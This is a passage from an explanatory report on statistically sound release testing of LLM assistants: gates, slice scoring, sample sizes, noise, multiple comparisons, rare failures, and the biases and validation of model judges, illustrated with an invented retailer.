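Using the same 70% for every measure would, oddly, send a build that failed 30% of its safety tests to a person for review instead of rejecting it outright. The paper's pseudocode also doesn't account for lower response times being better, so taken literally it would reject a build for answering in under 10.5 seconds. The real gate can't have worked that way, since it promoted several faster builds. But the mistake is easy to make, which is another reason to test a gate with known good and bad builds before relying on it.

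The gate promoted 36 of the 38 runs and rejected the other two, which both scored 50% on citing sources and 100% on task success. Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with parts of the gate removed. Removing the safety measure changed no decisions. All 38 runs would have passed if the gate had left out the citation measure, or if it had checked only task success and response time.

Maiorano says this confirms that the two builds were severe regressions, but the reasoning is circular. The citation measure was the only one that either build failed, so removing it was bound to let them through. Independent evidence could come from a reader confirming that the answers lacked sources they needed. The measure checks only whether a citation is present, not whether the source supports the claim.

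The timing also weakens the case, because the rejections were the first two runs in the series and the citation score was 100% by the third. Traces from before the study had scored 88 to 95%, so something was probably wrong in those first two runs. The problem could have been in the assistant or in the code that detects citations, and the study does not establish which.

The paper also does not report how many cases the 50% was based on. The measure counts only questions that require outside sources, so it covered only some of the 59 tests. The later scores of 86% and 90% are consistent with 6 out of 7 and 9 out of 10, but also with larger numbers. If the early runs had only two or four such questions, one or two answers decided the verdict.

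The 36 promotions are harder still to assess. The assistant had no outside customers yet, so nobody could learn whether a promoted build would have disappointed them. Maiorano designed the gate, chose its thresholds and analysed the results, with an outside check only on the grading of 60 individual cases. No run fell between the two thresholds, so the rule for sending a build to a person was never used. The study shows that a small company can run such a gate on every merge, at a median of about seven minutes a run, but it doesn't establish whether the gate makes the right decisions.

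### Scoring by slice

Even with separate measures, teams can miss a failure limited to one kind of case, such as worse answers about warranties, so they also score each slice, or subset, of the test cases. The retailer can define slices by topic, language, or how upset the customer is, and one case can belong to several.

Muse and colleagues built CASPER to find slices automatically, for applications where nobody knows in advance which cases belong together. They tried it on an agent that repairs software, using 500 real faults from 12 open-source projects. CASPER first runs the baseline on every case and logs the agent's steps. From each log it computes ten figures, such as the share of steps the agent spent on testing and how often it edited the same file. A search program then starts from random groupings and recombines them over thousands of rounds. It favours groupings whose slices differ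 from one another and each contain cases with the same outcome and similar logs.

CASPER runs each new version on only one to four cases from each slice. A statistical model trained on other changes estimates whether performance on each slice has worsened, and CASPER ranks the likely regressions first for full testing.

To see which slices had really declined, the researchers compared the results of both versions on every case. They took the results for Kimi and the two Claude models from a public leaderboard and ran the other versions themselves:

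| Change | Faults repaired before | After | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Reworded rules for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for issuing commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Both prompt changes were real edits by the agent's developers. The new command format let the agent repair 123 more faults, but results got worse on 12 slices.

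Some of those 12 may be due to chance. A slice counted as worse if it had even one more failure than before, and slices had between 5 and 19 cases. CASPER also groups passing cases together, and a slice made up entirely of passes can only stay the same or decline. If the agent passed one of those cases by luck, rerunning the same version could produce a "regression". The study did not include such a rerun, so we don't know how many slices would decline when nothing has changed.

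CASPER's ranking did better than a random order on all four changes. Rankings were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for listing the regressed slices earlier. With four cases per slice and the best of 12 configurations for each change, CASPER scored 0.58 to 0.61, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for random order. On the switch between Claude models, with three cases per slice, the worst configuration scored 0.37, below random order. Running four cases from each of 52 slices also takes 208 runs, or 42% of the full suite, which reduces the saving.

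The retailer doesn't need this method because its 1,000 cases are conversations short enough to run in full, and its staff already know that refunds and warranties are different subjects. The method makes more sense for agents that work for an hour on each case, but a team would have to replace most of the ten figures because they are specific to repairing software.

### From scores to a decision

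Companies disagree about how automatic the release decision should be. At Dropbox, every proposed change triggers about 150 test queries, with results in under ten minutes, and the system blocks the merge if a score crosses a fixed threshold. Kulkarni and colleagues say that changing one word in an instruction could badly reduce citation accuracy, and that they came to trust formal gates more than reading the prompt. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Mullen and Gunderman, two Google engineers, advise against blocking a change because of a single noisy run. They prefer to run tests in large batches and watch how the pass rates move.

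Google's advice makes sense for scores that vary by chance, but a trend takes time to appear, and a bad change could reach customers first. The advice makes little sense for serious failures, such as a reply that reveals another customer's address, because one case is enough to justify blocking the release. A reasonable compromise is for the retailer to block a release immediately when a serious failure is confirmed, and to repeat the test when an ordinary score drops.

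The invented retailer holds a candidate, such as version 43, for review if any slice loses more than two cases.

| | Version 41 | Version 43 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies revealing another customer's data | 0 | 0 | pass |
| Orders (400 cases) | 372 | 374 | pass |
| Deliveries (350 cases) | 322 | 327 | pass |
| Warranties (200 cases) | 170 | 167 | hold |
| Refunds (50 cases) | 45 | 44 | pass |

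The total rose from 909 to 912, but the warranty slice lost three cases, which triggers a hold. A colleague reads the three cases. In two, the grader had rejected "24 months" because it didn't match the expected answer, "two years". In the third, version 43 did leave out the shorter warranty on batteries. The head of customer service approves the release on condition that the support manager fixes the battery answer that week. A limit of two cases is crude, since losing two refund cases out of 50 is a much bigger decline than losing two order cases out of 400. The right limit depends on how much each slice's score varies by chance.

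A candidate that fails badly may also be worth repairing. In May 2026, DoorDash tested a switch from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the faster Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the scores dropped sharply. The engineers read the failures and found that the new model sometimes sent a search query in the wrong format, and that it needed explicit instructions where Sonnet had inferred what they wanted. They added code to correct the format and rewrote parts of the prompt. In the next test, the two models scored the same, within the harness's noise. DoorDash made the switch, which cut response times by 35%.

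## How small a decline can a test suite detect?

The invented retailer holds a candidate for review if any slice of its tests loses more than two cases. An unchanged assistant would sometimes lose three by chance, so the right limit depends on how often the retailer can tolerate false alarms, where a candidate is judged worse when it isn't, and missed regressions, where a worse candidate passes. A test's power is its chance of catching a real decline of a given size, so a test with 80% power misses one such decline in five.

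Moving the limit only trades one mistake for the other. To make both rarer, the retailer needs more cases or less noise.

### Cases needed to detect a three-point fall

Suppose the baseline handles 90% of conversations correctly and the retailer wants to detect a fall to 87%, which would mean 3,000 more bad conversations a day. (Anthropic found a drop of about this size in Claude Code only after release.) The retailer accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and wants 80% power. The test is one-sided, so it checks only for a decline.

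If each version gets its own random set of cases, a standard formula gives the number of cases per version. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a proposal for testing agents, states it in this form:

n = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p is the baseline's pass rate and q the candidate's. The numbers a and b come from the bell curve: a is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and b is 0.842 for 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much single pass-or-fail results vary. For the retailer:

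n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,400

With its 1,000 cases, the retailer would miss this fall about a third of the time. It can do much better by running both versions on the same cases. A case that both versions pass, or both fail, does not help to show which version is better, so only the cases whose result changes matter. If w is the share of cases that get worse and g the share that get better, the number needed is roughly

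n = (a + b)² × (w + g) / (w − g)²

If 4.5% of cases get worse and 1.5% get better, the pass rate again falls by three points, but about 410 cases are enough. The table gives the number of cases needed for other declines, still assuming that 1.5% get better.

| Pass rate falls from 90% to | Cases per version, separate sets | Cases, same set for both |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 155 | 80 |
| 85% | 540 | 200 |
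| 87% | 1,400 | 410 |
| 89% | 11,600 | 2,500 |

The smallest fall the retailer can detect is about 1.7 points with 1,000 shared cases and around 14 points with a subset of 50 refund cases.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted the test from a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the two versions are equally good, a case whose result changes is as likely to get better as worse. Suppose that 18 of the retailer's 410 cases get worse and 6 get better. With equally good versions, the chance of at least 18 of those 24 cases getting worse would be 1.1%. This is under the 5% limit, so the candidate fails. Someone who compared only the totals, 369 passes before the change and 357 after, would put the chance at about 9% and let the candidate through.

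Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tested whether techniques that make models cheaper to run also make them less accurate. One technique, which stores some of the model's intermediate numbers less precisely, lowered a small Llama model's accuracy by 0.79 points across several public test sets. If the technique had no real effect on accuracy, a result that extreme would occur by chance about once in 60,000 tries. Treating the original and modified models' scores as independent typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, enough to hide many real declines.

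They also recommend dropping cases whose results are unlikely to change, since running them costs money and doesn't help detect a decline. This makes sense for ordinary quality scores, but the retailer still has to keep a check that the assistant never reveals another customer's address, even if its result has never changed.

Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, but by less when more results change at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models on public tests. Wang's rule of thumb implies that about 9% of results would differ at 90% accuracy, in which case the retailer would need about 620 cases instead of 410. Two versions of one prompt probably differ less than two models do, and the retailer can check by counting how many results changed in past tests.

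By this standard, the three warranty cases that version 43 lost are weak evidence. If no other warranty result changed, and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the chance of all three being losses is one in eight. There would have to be five losses and no gains for that chance to fall below 5%. Holding the release was still sensible, because reading three cases takes minutes and one of them contained a real mistake about batteries. Automatically rejecting a candidate should require stronger evidence than sending it to a person for review.

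### Why ten runs of one case are not ten cases

If a team has only 100 test cases, running each one ten times gives a less precise score than running 1,000 different cases once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variation in a score into two parts, one from which questions are in the set and one from the model's varying answers to the same question. Repeated runs reduce only the second part, so if the set happens to contain unusually easy refund questions, running them again will not correct that.

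In Miller's worked example, the model's pass rates on the questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Running 100 such questions ten times each gives a score as precise as running 250 questions once. Even unlimited repetition would only match 300 questions run once. A team that treats the 1,000 results as independent will therefore think its score is twice as precise as it is.

The correct method is to average the runs of each case first and then treat the case as a single result. Repeated runs still help, particularly when both versions are tested on the same cases, because using the same cases already removes much of the variation due to the questions. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run per problem and each model's results analyzed separately, two models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant.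 Pairing the results or averaging many runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Near-copies of a test case cause the same problem as repeated runs. Five rewordings of "Where is my refund?" are likely to pass or fail together. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the calculated uncertainty on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. Treating each group of related cases as one unit corrects for this, which is especially important for cases generated from a template.

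### Where the noise comes from

Part of the variation comes from the random choice of words, and a tiny difference can grow over a long task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes two runs of one model on the same programming task at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and completed the task.

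Scores at temperature 0 can also differ from scores at the temperature an application uses. In the same experiments, the agent DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at temperature 0. A retailer that serves customers at temperature 0.3 should test at 0.3 and average several runs.

Another part comes from the machines. Memory, time limits and tool failures can affect an agent's results, as can the rounding differences on busy servers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, with six different allowances of computing resources. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strictest allowance and 0.5% under the most generous, where the success rate was 6 percentage points higher. Extra resources mostly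 prevented crashes up to about three times the recommended amount. Beyond that, they let the agent use methods that needed more memory, which made the test itself easier. Anthropic also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because response times did, but did not measure this.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used the same approach to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. The retailer could alternate between running the baseline and the candidate during a test, so that a slow hour affects both equally.

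Timeouts and tool failures can account for most of the variation. *ARIA* (2026), a system that uses a language model to test car infotainment screens, ran six scenarios five times each. Within each scenario, all the runs that reached a verdict agreed. The differences came mainly from runs that hit a limit on steps or retries and ended in an error. In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6% of 733 combinations of model and task gave the same result in every run at temperature 0. Most of the rest involved a few tasks with tight time or request limits. A harness should record "no result" separately from "wrong answer", but it shouldn't rerun every error without reporting it. If the candidate times out twice as often as the baseline because it makes more tool calls, customers will notice the extra timeouts too.

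The grader also adds noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) ran two agents three times each, and the standard deviation of their scores, a measure of typical spread, was 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. Rerunning only the model judge on fixed transcripts gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.8 points. For Kimi, the judge alone apparently varied more than the agent and judge together, which can't be right and happened because three runs give only a rough estimate of spread.

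*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calculates how many full runs a team needs to detect a difference between two versions. At the median spread it measured, 1.5 points on 500 tasks, a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each version, and a 1-point difference takes 36, or 18,000 attempts per version. These runs can show only which version is better on those 500 tasks. Wang points out that such a calculation leaves out the variation from choosing the tasks.

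Many teams underestimate the noise in their test results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing, from the same year, that the error margins in typical evaluations were 40 to 60% too small. If the true margin is twice the assumed one, a gate set for 5% false alarms will produce about 20%. Running the baseline against itself would reveal the higher rate.

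*LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) describes a small test of this kind by the software company Verne. Ten identical runs of a small Llama model on 150 maths problems scored between 81.3% and 86.0%. A rule that treats any 3-point gap as a regression would have flagged 10 of the 45 pairs of runs, while a paired test flagged none. However, with one run of 150 problems, the paired test could reliably detect only a change of about 8 points or more, so it could miss smaller real declines. Verne sells engineering services and the model is old, but the spread in scores is similar to the academic results.

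### Twenty metrics and one decision

If the retailer scores 20 independent metrics and blocks a release when any of them shows a significant decline at the 5% level, it will block an unchanged assistant 64% of the time. The assistant passes each metric 95% of the time, so it passes all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Real metrics overlap, since a reply that leaves out the refund deadline probably scores badly on both accuracy and completeness. The true false alarm rate would therefore be lower than 64%, but still high enough for staff to start ignoring the release gate.

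The best-known remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the metrics, leaving 0.25% for each. This brings the overall false-alarm rate down to about 5%, but a test that had 80% power to catch a decline in one metric now has only 37%. Restoring 80% power would take about 880 shared cases instead of 410. Bhardwaj uses a refinement called Holm's method, which relaxes the limit for the second-worst result once the worst has failed, and so on. This helps when several metrics decline at once, but a decline in a single metric still has to meet the 0.25% limit.

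Retesting is often a better choice. If a metric fails, the retailer tests it on a fresh set of cases and blocks the release only if the metric fails again. An unchanged assistant would then be blocked about 5% of the time, as with Bonferroni, but the power to detect a decline in one metric is 64% (0.8 × 0.8). The second set has to be new because rerunning the first would repeat any luck in how its cases were chosen. Somebody therefore has to keep replenishing a reserve of unused cases.

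The retailer could also choose a few metrics before the test to decide the release, and show the rest on a dashboard. With three deciding metrics, the false-alarm rate is 14% without any correction. But a decline that shows up only in the other 17 will not block the release. None of this should apply to hard gates against grave failures.

If the support manager writes ten versions of a prompt and keeps the highest scorer, part of its lead is probably luck. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a free program for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions and argues that such rankings need both pairing and a correction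 for the number of comparisons. The simplest precaution is to test the winning prompt again on cases that were not used to choose it.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A gate that can only pass or fail a candidate must do one or the other even when the evidence is weak. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". It runs an agent repeatedly on one scenario and calculates a range that probably contains the true pass rate. The agent passes if the whole range is above the required minimum and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. In the paper's example, the minimum is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The range is about 79 to 96% after 50 runs and 83 to 95% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85%, and the agent passes.

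A separate test compares a candidate with the baseline. The candidate fails if the decline is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the team chose beforehand. It passes if the decline is not significant and the test had enough power to detect that minimum. Anything else is inconclusive. Requiring a minimum decline keeps trivial declines from blocking a release, but it undermines the paper's claim about power. When the true decline equals the chosen minimum, the measured decline will fall short of it about half the time. In the retailer's example with 1,400 cases per version, a candidate with a true three-point decline would fail only about 50% of tests, get an inconclusive result in 30% and pass 20%. A team that wants to catch three-point declines should set the minimum lower, at perhaps one point.

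Another approach is to require evidence that the candidate is not much worse. The retailer sets the largest decline it would accept, say two points, and releases a candidate only if the data show that a larger decline is unlikely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets limits of this kind in advance. On 1,000 shared cases with 6% of results changing, the margin of error is about 1.3 points. Version 43 gained 0.3 points, so it is unlikely to be more than one point worse, and it passes. A candidate that lost one point would fail because its true loss could be 2.3 points, even though an ordinary test would find no significant decline. This approach is the better default for a company that cares more about its customers than about release speed. However, with too few cases, it will block nearly every candidate.

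*AgentAssay* also tries to make testing cheaper by using a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough to decide either way. In experiments with four models on shopping, support and coding tasks, this cut the number of runs per check by 78%, from 100 to 22, and the average cost from 29 cents to 6. However, the agents passed every run, and the method's own theory suggests a saving of only about half for agents that sometimes fail.

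The experiments also included no real regression, and trials with deliberately planted ones were still in preparation. A test that also compared how the agents worked, such as which tools they used and how many steps they took, detected "behavioral changes" with a reported power of 86%. Since no pass rate had fallen, it is unclear how many of these detections would have been useful warnings and how many false alarms. The full system reportedly saved 100% of the cost by analysing stored runs instead of making new ones. That can't work for a new prompt, which has no stored runs, and Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that comparing versions requires running the candidate.

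### Failures too rare to appear in the tests

Suppose the retailer draws 300 conversations at random and finds none in which the assistant promises a refund it shouldn't. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a rate of up to about 1% remains plausible, which for this retailer would mean 1,000 wrong promises a day. As a rule of thumb, after n cases with no failures, the rate could still be as high as 3/n. This rule applies only to cases drawn at random from real traffic, not to cases written by staff.

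A failure that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tests. At the retailer, it would happen about ten times a day. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 30,000 tests, which is as many conversations as the assistant handles in about seven hours.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind. If they think a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, 520 cases without a failure lower the probability of the worse rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability drops only to 44%. Choosing better-aimed tests can help far more than running more of them. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt is then as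 informative as about 4,400 random prompts without a failure when the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. However, it is difficult to know the two success rates for a real attack.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also tried to extrapolate from small tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each question in a set, they estimated how likely the model was to give a bad answer. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the highest ones rose in a regular way as the set grew, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it. They used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. For requests seeking dangerous information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

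A forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to worry, but it can't distinguish one failure a day from ten. The forecasts also depend heavily on which questions happen to be in the small set, and they assume that customers will ask the same kinds of question. Most of the experiments used the model's exact token probabilities, which a company renting a model may not be able to see.

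Two newer methods reduce the number of samples needed for a given question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from an altered model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration. They also found that harmless rewordings could change the chance of failure by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording can be far off for the next customer's. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the original model and devote more of the sampling to partly written replies that seem likely to end in failure. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which the retailer doesn't have. For something as serious as an unauthorised refund, a spending limit in the payment code would protect the retailer better than any number of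 tests it could run.

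## Can a language model be trusted to grade the tests?

The sample sizes worked out for the invented retailer assume that every grade is right. If a grader passes one in five wrong refund answers, running more cases will make the result more precise but will not correct that error.

### Four kinds of grader

Code can grade in two ways. An exact check compares the reply with a fixed answer or pattern, so it can mark a correct reply wrong because it says "two years" instead of "24 months". An executable test runs something, such as generated code or a refund in a copy of the payments system, and checks the result. Wording doesn't affect the grade, but the test doesn't check whether the customer got a clear explanation.

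Human raters can grade almost anything, including tone, but they are slow. At two minutes a reply, a person would need 67 hours to grade 1,000 replies from each of two versions, while a model judge takes minutes.

Anthropic's documentation recommends code as the first choice for grading, and many questions with slightly noisier automatic grading over a few that people grade carefully. Adding questions helps when the grader's errors are random, because they average out, but it doesn't correct a model judge that favours one kind of answer. The retailer should therefore use code to check refund amounts and leaked addresses, and a model judge only for what code can't check.

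### Rubrics and pairwise comparison

A judge can grade in several ways. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, distinguish giving one reply a score on a scale, choosing the better of two replies, and answering yes or no to each item on a list of criteria, called a rubric. Here is an invented rubric for the support assistant:

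| Question for the judge | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the reply state the rule that applies to this customer, according to the policy supplied? | fail |
| Does it include every exception that applies to this customer? | fail |
| Does the order record support every refund, date or discount it promises? | fail |
| Does it tell the customer what to do next? | dashboard only |
| If the customer reports a problem, does it acknowledge the problem? | dashboard only |

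The judge receives the customer's message, the reply, the policy and the order record, and must quote the sentence that supports each answer. It may answer "cannot tell", which sends the case to a person. The second question is there because version 42 left out exceptions. A judge asked only whether the reply was helpful might well have passed a short, confident and wrong "no" about the faulty headphones.

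Staff should first try the rubric on perhaps 50 replies. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports that people change their criteria as they grade. Staff should make any revisions before the judge grades the candidate, or they may adjust the rubric to suit the result.

Pairwise comparison works well for qualities that are hard to define, such as tone, since choosing the warmer of two replies is easier than scoring warmth out of ten. But the preferred reply can still contain factual errors, such as a wrong returns policy. The order of the two replies can also affect the result.

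### What sways a judge

Recent measurements of this order effect differ. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave seven model judges pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair already labeled as better. They changed one irrelevant feature at a time and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they resent the same prompt. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for the five from 2026.

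*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports much larger effects. Four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to choose a winner. GPT-OSS-120b contradicted itself by picking the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. These models are older, which may explain the larger effects, but the summaries may also have been harder to tell apart. Lukassen and colleagues tested a cheaper kind of judge that reports its confidence and found that its close calls changed most easily. In most of their tests, 30% of verdicts with less than 60% confidence changed, compared with 3% of those above 90%.

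Two versions of the retailer's prompt will often produce nearly identical replies, so many comparisons will be close. The retailer should run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, although this doubles the cost. Grading each reply separately against a rubric avoids the effect of order.

Running a judge twice with the answers in the same order would not reveal a bias toward one position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges with the models' built-in reasoning switched off. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, almost always repeated its verdicts, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. It also chose one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would choose it about half the time.

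The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers has changed direction. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models, judges favoured longer answers by 17.3% and people by 12.9%. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11 points more than people did, while two small models favoured them slightly less than people did. But all five of the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised padding, even when it was in the better answer. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. Since people tend to favour longer answers, a result so close to zero may partly reflect how they measured it.

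The "be concise" edit shortens replies, so the retailer can't assume that length won't bias the judge. A judge that penalises padding might score the shorter replies higher and overlook a missing exception. Tone could also affect the scores, since replies from the first concise version no longer apologised for late presents. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers in cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tones, and the rewriting affected the 2026 judges at least as much as the older ones. It may also have made some answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole effect.

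Judges can also favour their own work. Pombal and colleagues asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then checked the verdicts against the real test results. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, though 97% of its verdicts were right. This gap may arise because a model that misread a problem when writing the code misreads it again when grading. Most models showed only a small preference for their own work when judging instructions such as "no commas", which code can also check. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

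*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every medical judge it tested ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names made little difference. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such preference. Using a rubric, a judge called 5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average score of 0.874 and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. That study had only one model from each family, so it can't rule out the bias elsewhere.

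For most prompt changes, self-preference probably affects both versions about equally, because the same model writes both sets of replies. It matters when the retailer changes models, for example from Claude to Gemini, because a Claude judge might favour the old assistant. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias without removing it.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. A typical 2026 judge costs 37 times as much as these models. But the order of the answers biased all eight, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. At the study's prices, 10,000 verdicts would cost about $73 from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 40 cents from Jev, a typed decision model. For a release test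 of 1,000 cases, the saving is hardly worth the additional bias.

### Agreement with experts

Teams usually check a judge by comparing its grades with people's, but a high percentage of agreement can mean little. If two graders each pass 90% of replies at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

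A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The two random graders would score 0.

Published rates of agreement between model judges and experts vary widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gathered 13 studies in which agreement ranged from 66 to 96%, with a median of 83%. Ten studies reported kappas, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Agreement can also be much lower on one criterion than overall. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared a panel of three models with clinicians' consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across the criteria. The retailer should therefore calculate kappa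 for each question in its rubric.

On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues report agreement of 79 to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with three roughly equally common labels (first better, second better, tie), correcting for chance would lower 85% only to a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because their percentages exclude pairs that people called ties. Anyone quoting an agreement figure should say how ties were handled.

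Human graders also disagree with one another, so a model judge can't be expected to match all of them. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the average kappa between people was 0.80, and the study classed 27 of 54 models as human-like or better. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found an average kappa of 0.47 among three Thai bar examiners and 0.71 among three models. The study covered only 15 essay answers, and three disputed ones caused most of the gap. Models that agree with one another may also share mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant changes tended to sway different judges on the same prompts.

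### Sixty cases from a real gate

Maiorano made such a comparison for the marketing assistant's release gate, using 40 test cases that the gate's automatic checks had passed and 20 that they had failed. Two human evaluators and a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the replies without seeing the gate's verdicts. The judge was to accept a reply only if it addressed the question, invented nothing and stayed within safe limits.

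| Grader | Accepted, of 40 the gate passed | Accepted, of 20 the gate failed | Agreement with gate | Kappa with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 31 | 13 | 63% | 0.13 |
| Human 1 | 34 | 14 | 67% | 0.17 |
| Human 2 | 36 | 18 | 63% | 0.00 |

The counts for the two humans follow from the published agreement rates and kappas. The judge and the gate agreed on 38 cases, 31 passes and 7 failures. The judge accepted 73.3% of the replies and the gate 66.7%, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.733 × 0.667 + 0.267 × 0.333, or 57.8%. Kappa is then (0.633 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578), or 0.13. Human 2 accepted 90% of the replies the gate passed and 90% of those it failed, so Human 2's verdicts had no relation to the gate's.

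Maiorano concludes that the gate and the judge measure different things. The gate failed 20 replies, 16 because they were slow and 4 because the question was sent along the wrong internal route or there were faults in extracting the measurements. These problems may not be visible in a reply's text, and the judge accepted 13 of the 20. The humans accepted even more, which supports this explanation.

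But it covers only 13 of the 22 disagreements. In the other nine, the judge rejected replies that the gate had passed, citing problems such as cut-off text and invented product features. Either the gate had missed bad content in nine of the 40 replies it passed, or the judge was too unreliable to check the gate. Human 1 rejected six of those 40 replies and Human 2 rejected four, but the published totals don't show whether these were among the judge's nine. Having someone reread the nine replies would have been more informative than the kappa.

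A fairer test of the judge is its agreement with the two humans, who also saw only the text. Its kappa was 0.44 with Human 1 and 0.15 with Human 2, and the humans' kappa with each other was 0.36. So the judge was not clearly worse than a second person, but the humans agreed too little to provide a firm standard. With 60 cases, the 0.13 also has a margin of error of about ±0.29. The study therefore gives good reason to keep speed checks separate from content checks, but it doesn't validate the judge or the gate's verdicts on content.

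### What judge errors do to a gate

Suppose the retailer's judge passes 95% of good answers and fails 80% of bad ones. If t is the true share of good answers, g the share of good answers the judge passes, and b the share of bad answers it fails, the pass rate it reports is

p = t × g + (1 − t) × (1 − b)

Suppose the judge passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. When 90% of answers are good, it passes 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 87.5%. When 86% are good, it passes 84.5%. A four-point decline therefore looks like three points, because every difference is multiplied by 0.75, the gap between the two pass rates. Smaller differences take more cases to detect. If each version is tested on a separate set of cases, catching a fall from 90% to 87% would take about 2,900 cases per version, compared with 1,400 if the grading were error-free.

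The judge's errors also affect tests with a fixed minimum score. If the minimum is 90%, an assistant with a true rate of exactly 90% would fail because its reported rate would be 87.5%. When the true rate is below 80%, this judge makes the assistant look better than it is.

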